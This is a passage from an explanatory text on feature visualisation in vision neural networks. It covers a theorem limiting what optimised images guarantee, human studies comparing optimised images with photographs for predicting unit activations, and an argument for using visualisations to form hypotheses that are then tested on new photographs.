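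A known limit on how steeply the activation can change would also help. If the activation can change by at most L per unit of distance, every input within (f_max − f_min)/(2L) of the maximiser has an activation at or above the midpoint between f_min and f_max. When L is large, this guarantee covers only a tiny neighbourhood, so it is of little use for photographs that look quite different from the optimised image.

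The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser, but an unstable run doesn't reliably find the maximum. It shows only that the activation reaches a certain value at one input. The true maximum may be higher and at a different input, so the reader learns even less than the theorem allows. Better optimisation can close this gap but can't remove the limit that the theorem describes.

The result concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't show that readers will usually be wrong about units in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but nobody knows how often trained networks contain similar ones. The theorem also extends to the most activating photographs, since two units can share their top ten images and respond differently to everything else. It is therefore a reason to test interpretations on new images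 rather than to prefer photographs to visualisations.

### How well people predict activations from the images

Experiments can test whether readers do better in practice than the theorem can guarantee. Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. The example images were either photographs or optimised images made with the 2017 method.

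Optimised images were informative, but less so than photographs. Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images, 92% with photographs and close to chance without any examples. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap between photographs and optimised images was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants. Results did not differ significantly with participants' familiarity with neural networks, or between randomly chosen channels and those picked for being easy to interpret.

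*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested a more specific advantage of optimised images. *Feature Visualization* had argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that merely accompany them. If so, people who have seen optimised images should be good at predicting how the activation changes when part of a photograph is covered. The 2021 paper introduced the covered-photograph task that the MACO study later used. In one copy of a strongly activating photograph, a square hid the part that mattered most to the unit's activation, and in the other it hid the part that mattered least.

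| Experiment | Optimised images | Photographs | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, nine images of each extreme | 72% | 91% | – |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one strongly activating image | 64% | 73% | – |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

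In the covering task, optimised images helped a little but no more than photographs. Simple rules that don't use the examples did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible was correct about 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied area. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. The squares had a fixed size and may often have covered only part of the important feature, which would limit anyone's score.

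Two years later, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the original task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were again more helpful than optimised images. Optimised images were more useful for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for its ordinary counterpart, but photographs were still better.

The researchers also tested a harder version of the task, using photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activation instead of the very ends of its range. Accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance in both networks tested, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People could recognise what drives a unit to its extreme but could say little about its responses slightly below that, which is the kind of failure the theorem allows.

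Even the higher scores overstate what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-choice task with photographs but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, although these replacements should have been almost useless. They could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer without knowing what the unit detects. Because this shortcut helps more in some networks than in others, raw scores for different networks aren't comparable.

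Colin and colleagues then designed tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer, using latents of sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Each participant saw an image optimised with MACO, nine strongly activating photographs and maps of where the latent responded in them. Some participants clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new photograph, and others described the latent in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click score ranged from 71 to 86 across the networks, so people had learned something about the latents. But the optimised images and photographs appeared together, so we can't tell from the scores how much the optimised images contributed.

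A reader's feeling that a picture is clear is weak evidence that their interpretation is right. Participants were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, but this network came last for both click scores and agreement between descriptions.

People have done better with newer visualisation methods, as the earlier results for MACO and VITAL show, but these results need careful interpretation when the images resemble the reference photographs by design. Görgün and colleagues also asked people how well the images for inner neurons matched strongly activating photographs, and VITAL received far more high ratings than other methods. Since VITAL matches the statistics of such photographs, these ratings mainly confirm that it works as designed. The covering task is a stronger test because participants have to predict an activation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025),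 which also reports the MACO experiment, suggests a parallel study with meaningful directions in a network's activation space instead of output units.

The experiments with people compare methods and networks, not stable and unstable runs, so we can't tell from them how much more people would learn if every image had settled and recurred across restarts. In a small analysis of 84 GoogLeNet units, Geirhos and colleagues found that units were easier for people to interpret if the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the ascent (a correlation of −0.36). They found no relationship between ease of interpretation and how far the whole run departed from a straight line. They call the evidence very preliminary.

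### The case for using the images to form hypotheses

Feature visualisation is still useful. In the original two-choice task, people who saw optimised images did clearly better than people who saw none, and an optimised image can draw attention to a pattern that nobody would have thought to test. Researchers can also use optimisation to answer questions for which a fixed dataset may have no examples, such as how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well. The 2017 article warned, however, that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

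Explainable Intelligent Systems defends the method by comparing it with exploratory analysis in psychology. Researchers may search their data freely for interesting patterns, but they can't then present the search as a test of those patterns, because a test requires them to decide in advance what they will measure. Similarly, a researcher may try many recipes until an image suggests an idea, as long as the evidence for the idea comes from somewhere else. The conference poster by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues also recommends visualisations for exploration and not for confirmation.

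For unit 143, this would mean turning "fur texture" into a prediction before looking at more photographs. For example, close-ups of fur with no head visible should activate the unit at least half as strongly as the dog photographs that activate it most, while hairless dogs should not. New photographs can then disprove the idea, whichever run produced the image that suggested it. So an image from an unstable run can still be useful, although it is more likely to suggest ideas that fail the test.
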